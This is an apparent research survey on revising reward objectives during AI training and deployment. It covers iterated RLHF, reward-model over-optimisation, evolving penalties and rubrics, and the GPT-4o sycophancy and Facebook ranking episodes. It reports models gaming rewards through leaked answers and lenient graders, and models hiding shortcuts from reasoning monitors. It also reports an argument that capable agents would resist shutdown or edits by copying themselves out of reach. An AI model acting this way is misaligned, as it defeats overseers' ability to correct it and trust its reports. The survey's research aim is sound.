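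An agent that asks its mentor first avoids the main weakness of learning from surprises, where the harm comes before the lesson. But the agent is only about as safe as its mentor. In the power-grid example, the designer had not foreseen that the agent might loosen the limits for protective shutdowns. A mentor with the same blind spot might approve the change.

### Rewards that follow their users

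Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose building revision into the system. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. A neural network would turn measurements of the world into a reward that suits the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to adjust the combination. They call this *bi-level optimisation*: the agent optimises the measurements, and the system optimises the choice of measurements for user feedback.

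They argue that trial and error can therefore often correct a misaligned reward gradually. A system told to make paperclips would change course when people showed concern, well before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for each other when someone games those targets, and accept that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also want people to judge results rather than plans, as in tasting the cake instead of reading the recipe, which should help with harms that are easy to feel but hard to foresee.

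The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that iterative reward design works now, and expects it to keep working for some time and to make a lot of money. But he argues that an agent that plans well enough will eventually plan to avoid being switched off or edited. It might behave well until it had copied itself somewhere out of reach, and no later change to the reward would undo that. Byrnes also expects developers to train away any early warning signs and then conclude that they have solved the problem.

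He separately objects that the flexibility of bi-level optimisation doesn't help if every reward the system can choose would be dangerous when pursued by a powerful agent. He describes a choice among such rewards, built from 100 measurements, as "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

Silver and Sutton could use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results to answer this second objection well. In the four-attribute example, optimising any fixed pair of attributes to the limit ends badly, but optimising a sequence of such pairs leads to the best possible state. A set of rewards can therefore be useful even if none of them is safe to optimise indefinitely, provided that someone switches between them in time. Silver and Sutton also expect real-world experiments such as drug trials to slow progress, because they take time. That would help to meet the speed condition in Proposition 4, though not for agents that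 work on software. Slow processes also delay the evidence of harm.

Byrnes's first objection is harder to answer. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine pursues its current proxy and never plans for the next review, and they say that it must not hinder the human from changing the proxy. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over years. Such an agent has a reason to care what its reward will be next month, because a new reward may stop it from achieving what the present one favours.

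Silver and Sutton suggest a solution in a footnote, which is to treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall objective. The agent would then want to adjust the lower-level reward whenever the user was unhappy, and would have no motive to resist the change. Byrnes replies that it would then have a motive to obtain good feedback by any means, including force. His objection also applies to milder cases, such as the Meta chatbot that collected hearts by saying goodbye, a response to feedback that nobody intended.

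A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued, more hopefully, that developers may have to solve the problem before they can build anything very powerful, because agents that game their rewards also write papers and code that look good but don't work. Byrnes replied that developers could withhold the reward until they were sure of the result, for example until the money was in the bank. That would make agents useful but not trustworthy, and it would work only until an agent could seize control of the reward. He added that it would not work for alignment research, where people are easily convinced by wrong answers and may never find out that they were wrong.

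Some goals may also give an agent no reason to resist revision. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a mathematical method for modifying any goal from a broad class so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates sent through designated channels. Under a further condition on how the environment responds, the agent still acts as it would have under the original goal as long as no update arrives. If the proof holds for realistic agents, the conflict Byrnes describes between pursuing a goal and accepting a new one is not inevitable. Developers would still have to train an agent that has such a goal, and an agent that only appeared to have it would pass the same reviews.

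## What happens when a reward model is retrained as the policy changes?

The further a policy moves from the base policy, the less reliable the reward model becomes. Iterated RLHF is meant to fix this by retraining the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's outputs.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes retraining reward models and policies about once a week on fresh judgements from crowdworkers. Researchers usually trace regular retraining to this paper, though *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also credits 2020 work on summarisation by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues.

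Bai and colleagues had found that their reward models were unreliable at high scores. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. At first both models gave the policy similar scores. After about 150,000 training samples the scores diverged, and the model used for training gave the higher one. The team attributed this to a shortage of data on high-scoring responses. Early policies seldom wrote excellent responses, so the training data contained few comparisons between two of them. A policy trained to score highly writes more such responses, which people can then compare.

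To check that the new comparisons were better and not just more numerous, the team trained two policies on equal amounts of data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from early models. The other came in equal parts from early models, from the best of several samples, and from retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. However, their choices were harder to predict for pairs from retrained policies, where the final reward model was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for pairs from early models.

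New comparisons help only if they contain information the reward model lacks. Some early Anthropic policies answered every slightly sensitive question by recommending therapy. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because crowdworkers produced it by trying to provoke harmful responses and then picking the *more* harmful of two. Their choices showed what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful answer to a difficult request looked like.

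### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether retraining cures over-optimisation, postpones it or just changes its form. Each round of their experiment went as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each instruction.
2. A gold reward model, standing in for human labellers, picks the better one.
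3. The researchers combine these comparisons with earlier ones and train a new reward model.
4. They combine the new reward model with earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting policy and optimise it against the result.

The last three steps each involve a choice:

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from every round, with the total held constant |
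| Reward model | The latest only; the average or lowest score from all rounds' models; one model with their weights averaged |
| Starting policy | The base policy; the last round's final policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final policies |

The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each of the four rounds used 1,000 instructions. The researchers repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

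In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy. When each round's policy restarted from the base policy, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, because outputs that exploited the reward model in one round became training data for the next. Gains faded after about three rounds because there was less to correct, but some over-optimisation remained in every configuration, partly because each new policy can still move beyond the latest data. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of proxy and gold scores instead of the averages, the mismatch grew again at large distances in every round.

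Pooling all the comparisons worked best, and the advantage seems to come mostly from having more data. By the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others, and sampling from all rounds without increasing the total was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Fresh data matters too, since the fourth round went much better than the first even when both used only their own 1,000 comparisons. This agrees with Anthropic's equal-sized comparison, though it comes from the one configuration with only four seeds.

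Combining the reward models was less useful than pooling the data. With the smaller models, averaging their scores or weights brought little or no improvement over using the newest one. With the larger models, taking the average or lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data, but required running several reward models throughout training.

The base policy was the safest starting point for training against the retrained reward model. Restarting there discards any bad behaviour the last policy had learned, while the comparisons that exposed it remain in the reward model's training data. It also discards any useful progress, which limits how far the policy can improve.

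Runs that continued from the last policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since a policy that nearly always writes the same thing gives reinforcement learning few alternatives to reward. The KL penalty probably didn't help either. It measured distance from each round's starting policy, so nothing pulled an over-optimised policy back towards the base policy. The blended starting point gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

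These results come from a small policy. Wolf and colleagues justify its size partly by citing Gao's finding that policy size made little difference to over-optimisation, but Raychev's later results cast doubt on that finding.

A deeper limitation is that the gold model's standard never changes and its labels always match that standard. The experiment can therefore test how well repeated rounds approximate a fixed objective, but not whether they help people discover an unclear one. The advice to pool all the data may depend on the standard staying fixed. If labellers' criteria drift, as those of Shankar's practitioners did, the oldest comparisons reflect a standard the labellers have abandoned, and a reward model trained on the pooled data keeps learning from it.

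### Rounds that do not settle

Nothing guarantees that the rounds of retraining converge. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a *performatively stable* model from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and retraining on that policy's outputs gives back the same reward model. Repeated retraining has been proved to reach such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a slight change in the reward can make a very different policy the best one.

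Suppose answers improve up to 300 words and get worse after that, but the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The base policy writes 100 to 200 words, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and the next policy writes 600. Retrained on comparisons among those answers, the reward model learns that shorter is better, and a new policy trained from the base policy writes 50 words. Those answers are too short, so the reward model switches back at the next retraining. Pooling the data from every round would dampen the swings, but no amount of data would let this reward model represent a peak at 300 words.

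Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even reinforce the errors it should correct. They treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's outputs. A policy that took this response into account would maximise

reward-model score + effect of this output on future reward

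The second term measures how adding an output to the training data would change the retrained reward model, and whether that change would raise or lower the policy's average reward. Standard RLHF omits this term and treats the reward model as fixed. The policy then exploits whatever the current reward model overrates, and the resulting data distort the next one. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. They add an approximation of the missing term back as a penalty, which prevented the collapse in toy problems and in a language model of about a billion parameters.

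The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to any set of data, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also assumes that the reward model trains only on the current policy's outputs, but Wolf's best configuration pooled data from several policies, which may be why it improved steadily. Gauthier and colleagues found collapse most likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people want, which is consistent with Wolf's finding that larger reward models did better than smaller ones.

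Oddly, the remedy's extra term gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overrating them. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the overall effect is still corrective, because a policy that looks ahead will avoid outputs whose high scores will drop after retraining.

### From rounds to continuous updates

If weekly retraining helps, more frequent retraining might help more. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on a 9-billion-parameter model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their *offline* version collected all its comparisons from the base policy. The *periodic* version pooled the data after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained from scratch, restarting from the base policy. The *online* version adjusted both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

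The online version needed far fewer comparisons than the offline one. Another version also chose which responses to compare, by keeping 100 slightly different estimates of the reward and selecting the pair on which they differed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the result that the offline version reached with 200,000. The researchers project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

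Like Wolf's continued runs, which failed, the online version does not restart from the base policy. Earlier online methods collapsed after some number of updates. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm normally raises the probability of a response that the reward model prefers and lowers that of its rival by the same amount. They prevented collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the signals for both responses. This may work because reasonable responses no longer lose probability just for being compared with slightly better ones. Wolf's advice to restart may apply only to long rounds of optimisation, and not to many small updates.

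A large reward model simulated the human choices and also graded the results, so this experiment shares the main limitation of Wolf's. Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta collected new conversations, had annotators compare responses and retrained its reward models. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4 per cent on one measure. Meta changed many things between versions and did not run the same process without retraining, so it is unclear how much retraining contributed. Engagement is also only a proxy for what users want.

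Some methods update the reward model without new human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on fresh samples from the policy with self-supervision. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates two policy updates with one reward-model update, and takes some labels from the original reward model. Such methods may keep a reward model usable on unfamiliar text. But if people dislike something the original model scored highly, there is no obvious way for the update to reveal it.

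### Penalties written during training

It is also possible to leave the reward model alone and correct its mistakes while the policy trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call their method Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs along with their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits among the outputs that scored above average, and adds at most one of them to a list of penalties. A smaller language model then checks every output against the list, and the policy trains on

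reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A reply that scores 2.0 but triggers two penalties gets 1.0, which is less than a reply that scores 1.5 and triggers none. Each penalty is a temporary patch, removed once no sampled output triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on clinical counselling, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and on short stories, with one based on readers' preferences. A 35-billion-parameter policy trained for 200 steps on each task. Separate benchmarks measured quality, with a language model as judge:

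| Task and method | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6), reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (0 to 100), reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The policies trained without penalties scored higher on the reward model but lower on the benchmarks. By the end, about 60 per cent of their counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of their stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policies' private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

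Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model given only one reply at a time cannot detect that most replies do it. The team therefore tried training on longer conversations, where the reward model's input included up to three of the policy's earlier replies. Without penalties, quality still rose and then fell.

The language model that proposed the penalties was also the benchmark judge, so it might have given higher scores to policies that avoided what it had proposed penalising. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and also scored Dynalize higher at the end, by 0.46 and 0.64 points. This bias is therefore an unlikely explanation for the counselling result, but there was no such check for the stories.

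Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the training outputs, each with a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61 per cent, compared with 78.48 per cent before. A policy trained on the new reward model alone improved and then declined, much as before. Dynalize still helped with the new model, but it had to keep running and finding new penalties.

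The researchers say that the policy mostly found different faults to exploit. One was extreme brevity, with replies such as "Night." This looks like an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties were for padding. But "stacked multi-part questions" appears on both the old and new lists of penalties, and several other new penalties closely resemble old ones, such as the penalty for repeating the patient's words before asking a question. The retraining may therefore have failed to remove some of the faults it targeted.

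This is weaker evidence against retraining than it first appears. Anthropic's rounds collected new human judgements, whereas these labels came from the old reward model's scores and a language model's verdicts. There was also only one round, while Wolf's results improved over about three. Still, the accuracy figures support the earlier lesson from Raychev's judges that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will remain under optimisation.

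### Rubrics that change with the policy

Written rubrics can change during training too. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports with citations. At each step, another language model read several reports on the same question and added criteria to the rubric. Some of these criteria rewarded useful findings that the rubric had missed, and others penalised tricks such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. The initial criteria stayed in place throughout.

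Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The gain was modest, but it did not seem to require a stronger model as grader. When the researchers used the small model they had started from to write the criteria and judge the reports, training still added 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 points using GPT-4.1 and its smaller version.

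To limit the length of the rubric, Shao and colleagues kept the added criteria on which the current reports' scores differed most and dropped any on which all the reports scored the same. If every report copied its sources, the criterion against copying would therefore be dropped. Keeping it would not help immediately, because the training algorithm compares each report only with others on the same question, and a penalty that applies to all of them cancels out. Dynalize uses the same kind of comparison, so both methods have to penalise a habit before every output shows it.

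*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains both the policy and the model that writes the scoring rubric at every step, because a fixed rubric may be so strict early in training that every answer scores badly and the policy has nothing to learn from. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) retrains the rubric-writing model on pairs of answers that the current rubric failed to separate.

Both methods favour criteria that distinguish between answers, but these may measure something nobody cares about. If the rubric changes often enough, training could drift away from what its designers asked for while the scores still look good. *MetaRubric* (2026) guards against this by revising criteria in response to the policy's errors while keeping the requirements of the initial rubric, though this also preserves any mistakes in those requirements.

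All of these methods respond only after the policy misbehaves. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training begins. This could prevent the faults that a simulation can reveal, but a designer would still need to watch the training run for the rest.

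## What have deployments and repaired training tasks revealed?

Companies also revise objectives in products already in use. These products have no gold score, and the first sign of harm may be a complaint. Two such revisions, at OpenAI and Facebook, are unusually well documented.

### OpenAI's thumbs-up signal

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' ratings, changed how the model handled memory, and brought in fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

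This can happen even if no single signal gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.66. At 50 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes at 40 per cent, so a team that tried a small weight and saw no harm would have learned little about a larger one.

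OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. Its trial with a small number of users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. These measures were similar to the new reward signal, and a model trained to collect thumbs-up should do well on them, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a fault in the ratings. Some expert testers, who provided a more independent check, felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the trial users liked the model, and later described this as the wrong call.

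Users quickly noticed the flattery. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and quoted the model telling someone, "You are divine and chosen." Late on the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery but did not change the trained policy. Fully restoring the old model took about 24 hours.

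In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account three days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before launch and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. Most of these changes make OpenAI more likely to notice a bad objective. Only the new weight on long-term satisfaction changes the objective, and long-term satisfaction is also a proxy and takes longer to measure.

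It remains unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI introduced and withdrew the changes together. The company says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company was changing the goal of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees, from showing people relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook appeared to be replacing a crude proxy with one closer to what it wanted.

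Facebook turned the goal into a points system, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with adjustments for how the people were connected. Ten significant comments, even from people arguing, were therefore worth about as much as 300 likes.

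Facebook's researchers later found that misinformation and violent or toxic posts were especially common among reshares, and that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage to do better in the ranking. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent. That figure was not measured, and Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, but the researchers' findings are consistent with what one would expect from the points system.

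Facebook revised the score in stages. In 2020 it removed a boost for posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions, the same score the change was meant to fix.

Facebook had more success with another revision. It had counted an angry reaction as five likes, and the Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company had cut this weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. Facebook had taken more than two years to find out that the feared drop in activity would not happen. OpenAI needed only days because it could restore the old model. Facebook could restore an old formula, but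 publishers who had adapted to the new one would not necessarily return to their earlier habits.

### A hundred rounds of patches

Both companies were correcting faults that people had noticed. What happens if someone keeps patching every fault as soon as it appears? Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this in 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 imitate real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds. Each round goes as follows:

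1. The policy, a language model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules, the scoring system and all patches so far, and writes several plans.
2. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, which the policy never sees, and works out the score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. The others earn reward according to their rank, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
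4. Each successful loophole becomes a new patch in plain language, which the policy reads in the next round.

The policy was trained on the score and was not told to look for loopholes, but in the historical systems it rediscovered 61 per cent of the amendments that real authorities had made. The same model without this training, prompted repeatedly with a growing list of patches, rediscovered 43 per cent.

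Most runs lasted ten rounds, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100:

| Rule system | Round with the best score | Loopholes found by round 100 | Patches added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Airline tickets | 0 | 65 | 54 |
| Basketball salary cap | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Drug patents | 12 | 64 | 58 |
| Credit cards | 1 | 32 | 32 |

No run beat its best score after round 50, but the policies kept finding loopholes. The patches helped somewhat, since later loopholes yielded lower scores. They may also have become strict enough to block legitimate plans, because in four of the five systems no plan passed in the last round. The number of loopholes rose partly because of the set-up, which rewards the policy for its rank among the surviving plans, however low their scores.

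Liu and colleagues attribute the exploits' persistence to the patches, many of which prohibited the visible feature that had earned points but left the mechanism behind it untouched. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans used the same underlying exploit in a form that fit the wording of the patches.

American drug law has developed in a similar way. A company with a patented drug profits from every month that cheaper copies stay off the market. In 2003 Congress limited companies to one automatic 30-month delay for each application to sell a copy. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that deals paying competitors to stay off the market can be challenged under competition law. As of 2026, Congress had not passed bills against other methods, such as moving patients to a slightly altered product. Each rule removed one way of delaying competitors, but delay remained profitable. The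 patches in the simulation came in roughly the same order, and later ones added the restrictions that Congress has only debated.

Multiplying every penalty in the scoring system by up to 20 delayed the first loophole, but the policy still found most of the historical ones. A KL penalty, the usual remedy for over-optimisation, did not solve the problem either. On three rule systems, the policy rediscovered 70 per cent of the amendments without a KL penalty, and between 67 and 73 per cent with one at five different strengths. This is probably because the loopholes lie close to the base policy, since sampling many plans from the untrained model matched 54 per cent of the historical amendments. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the base policy, which helps when the proxy fails on unfamiliar outputs, but here the proxy failed on plans that the model could already write.

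The experiment greatly simplifies real institutions. A language model matched loopholes to amendments, though human reviewers agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Language models also wrote the patches. Liu and colleagues did not test expert review or formal checking of the rules, so the results show that automatic patching can fail in this way, but not how well a careful regulator would do.

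### A leaked answer and a lenient grader

In ordinary training, the rules are often a set of software tests, and a loophole is any way to pass them without doing the work. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model on several kinds of office and programming tasks. In one set of tasks, the model had to add a complete feature to a piece of software. Some of the test environments still contained copies of the finished code, and the model learned to find them.

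In one early run, the model used a leaked answer in 12.33 per cent of all its attempts at these tasks and in 42.84 per cent of those that earned a positive reward. An attempt that used a leaked answer was therefore about five times as likely to be rewarded as one that did not, and a shortcut with that advantage would tend to spread during training. Someone who checked only a random sample of all attempts would have found it in about one in eight and might have thought it a minor problem.

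Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked copies they had identified and protected the tests against tampering. They do not report how often the model found other leaks afterwards, so their figures are better evidence of how large the problem was than of how well the repair worked.

Another fault in the same project took three repairs. In the office tasks, a language model graded the work, and it was too lenient about malformed commands, which the software rejects without carrying them out. One attempt received full marks although the software had rejected 90 of its commands. Within two steps, every attempt in the training batch contained such errors, and soon afterwards the reward collapsed. The team returned to an earlier version of the model each time and tried something stricter:

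| Restarted from step | Change | Next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each malformed command, with a minimum reward of zero | Step 146 |
| 130 | Also shorten attempts from 150 turns to 50 | Step 187 |
| 170 | Also end the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed command | None by step 270 |

The first repair penalised the fault but capped the penalty. An attempt with 90 rejected commands lost no more than one with ten, and an attempt already heading for a low score could lose little more. The second repair gave the model fewer opportunities for error. Only the third ensured that no attempt containing the fault could earn any reward. It lasted at least 100 steps, compared with 76 for the first repair and 57 for the second. This is encouraging, but the record is still short.

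### Checking that a repair works

A repair can also fail because nobody tests it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined programming tasks in which a model has to fix a reported bug. Each task comes with a reference solution and tests that determine the reward. A task is *hackable* if its tests accept a wrong solution.

The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported that 28.6 per cent of 49 tasks were hackable and that a language model had repaired 9 of the 11 it worked on. By November, Rajan had run the supposed exploits and repairs alongside the reference solutions, and both results had shrunk. In three of the 14 "hackable" tasks, the attacking model had passed the tests only by writing the correct fix. That lowered the rate to 22.4 per cent. (A stronger attacking model raised it again, to 57.8 per cent, so the figure describes the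 attacker as well as the tests.)

The repairs were much less successful. To block an exploit, one language model wrote extra tests, and a language-model judge assessed whether they would work. When Rajan ran 105 of the new tests on the reference solutions, 65 rejected the correct answer. Adding those tests to the reward would have penalised models for getting the task right. In the run that allows the fairest comparison, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

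Rajan's later repairs had to meet a stricter standard: the reference solution must pass the new test and the wrong solution must fail it. In data used to train a public coding agent, the audit found 324 wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. Rajan produced working tests against 290 of them. Language models made the final judgement that these fixes were wrong, with no human check, but running the code shows whether each new test separates the two solutions.

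A test written against one wrong solution is only guaranteed to reject that solution, but it may reject others too. On eight tasks from another benchmark, new tests written against 12 wrong solutions also rejected 19 others that had previously passed. Nobody has reviewed those 19, so some or all of them may have been correct.

Large repair efforts leave faults too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacking model then found wrong solutions that passed in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. One of these solutions was little more than a table of answers to the tested questions. The repairs did not make the tests safe to optimise against, though without the same attack on the old version, it is hard to say how much they helped.

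### Repairs that held

The Chinese company Xiaomi looked for leaks in its training environments before training began. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a family of models, describes how engineers removed leftover solutions from the environments and cut off access to published fixes. They then had an AI agent search for remaining exploits. The agent found many that the engineers had not seen in training, so they blocked those and ran the agent again, repeating the process until it found no working exploit.

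During training, Xiaomi's staff regularly audited the model's attempts for new shortcuts. A grading model also compared attempts at the same programming task, and any attempt it confirmed had used a leaked or outside answer received zero reward. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent throughout. Xiaomi's experience with the attacking agent shows the risk of patching only the shortcuts that turn up in ordinary training, because a policy may not have found the others yet.

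The clearest before-and-after comparison is in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models long tasks in data processing and programming. The original environments followed common practice and let the models access grading scripts and related files. The hardened ones restricted access to files, protected the grading process, checked intermediate steps and randomised some intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of attempts, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. One model that had copied its answer from a file meant for the grader did the task honestly once it could no longer access that file.

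The models in this comparison were not learning from the hardened environments, so the result shows that hardening stops exploits they already tended to use, but not what a policy would find after thousands more attempts. Every model, including two that had never cheated on the standard tasks, also used more exploits on more difficult versions. Thaman expects hardening to help less as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

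Still, the kind of exploit probably explains much of the sharp contrast with Liu's hundred rounds. A leaked answer is an accident of the task's setup, so an engineer can delete it and the task still rewards what it was meant to reward. In the drug-patent system, the profit from delay was part of the scoring, so a ban on one form of delay left every other form as attractive as before. The Facebook case fits this account too. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero removed the reward for provoking anger, whereas a rule against particular angry posts would have left publishers looking for others.

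### Penalising the evidence

Xiaomi's figure of under 2 per cent counts only confirmed hacks, so it would fall if the policy either stopped taking shortcuts or became better at hiding them. An accident at Google shows how different these two outcomes can be.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. The penalty would have looked successful to anyone who counted only the shortcuts that the model discussed openly, which fell by 61 per cent. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

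The model could avoid this penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning. Leaving it out was the better option because the model kept whatever reward the shortcut earned. The patch therefore partly hid the evidence that developers would have needed to repair the objective. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

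Models' written reasoning is worth protecting as evidence of exploits. Among the models in Thaman's benchmark that showed their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit rationale, usually that the exploit was a sensible way to save time. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28 per cent, even though nobody had trained these models on the benchmark to leave such rationales out.

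Penalising actions carries a milder form of the same risk. If a grader gives zero reward to every attempt in which it catches the policy copying an answer, training still favours copying that the grader misses. Deleting the answer avoids this, since a policy gains nothing by hiding its search for a file that no longer exists. Where deletion is impossible, developers at least need a measure that the policy cannot improve by changing what it says. Thaman calculated exploit rates from records of the commands each model ran and the files it read and wrote, so a model could not have lowered its rate by writing more innocent-looking reasoning.

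## Can the system influence the objective it is supposed to learn?

A system's behaviour can affect the feedback it learns from, but the methods described so far mostly treat that feedback as information about what people want. A system that earns reward under an objective it is still learning can score well either by doing what people want or by steering their feedback towards an objective that is easier to satisfy. The limits that Amin and colleagues proved on the number of surprises do not cover steering, because the proofs assume that every demonstration reflects the same hidden reward.

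### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the problem with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts a reward function that pays 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts one that pays only 1, because the example assumes that success comes more easily to bankers. The child stands for an AI agent in the following model:

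1. The agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each. The complete record is a history, h.
2. The agent does not know which environment µ it is in, but it has a probability for each. Here, the environment is what each parent would answer.
3. A *learning process* gives the probability P(R | h) that R is the right reward function, for each candidate R and each complete history.
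4. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the average, over possible histories, of the sum over all R of P(R | h) × R(h).

The formula scores each history with the reward function that the same history produced. The agent can therefore raise its score by changing the reward function as well as by doing better under it.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent can expect to learn is the same, on average, whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*. A stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward depends only on facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule P(R | µ) such that, summing over environments,

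P(R | h) = Σ P(R | µ) × P(µ | h)

The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward is right there. In the career example, the answer depends on what the agent believes about the parents:

| Agent's belief | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
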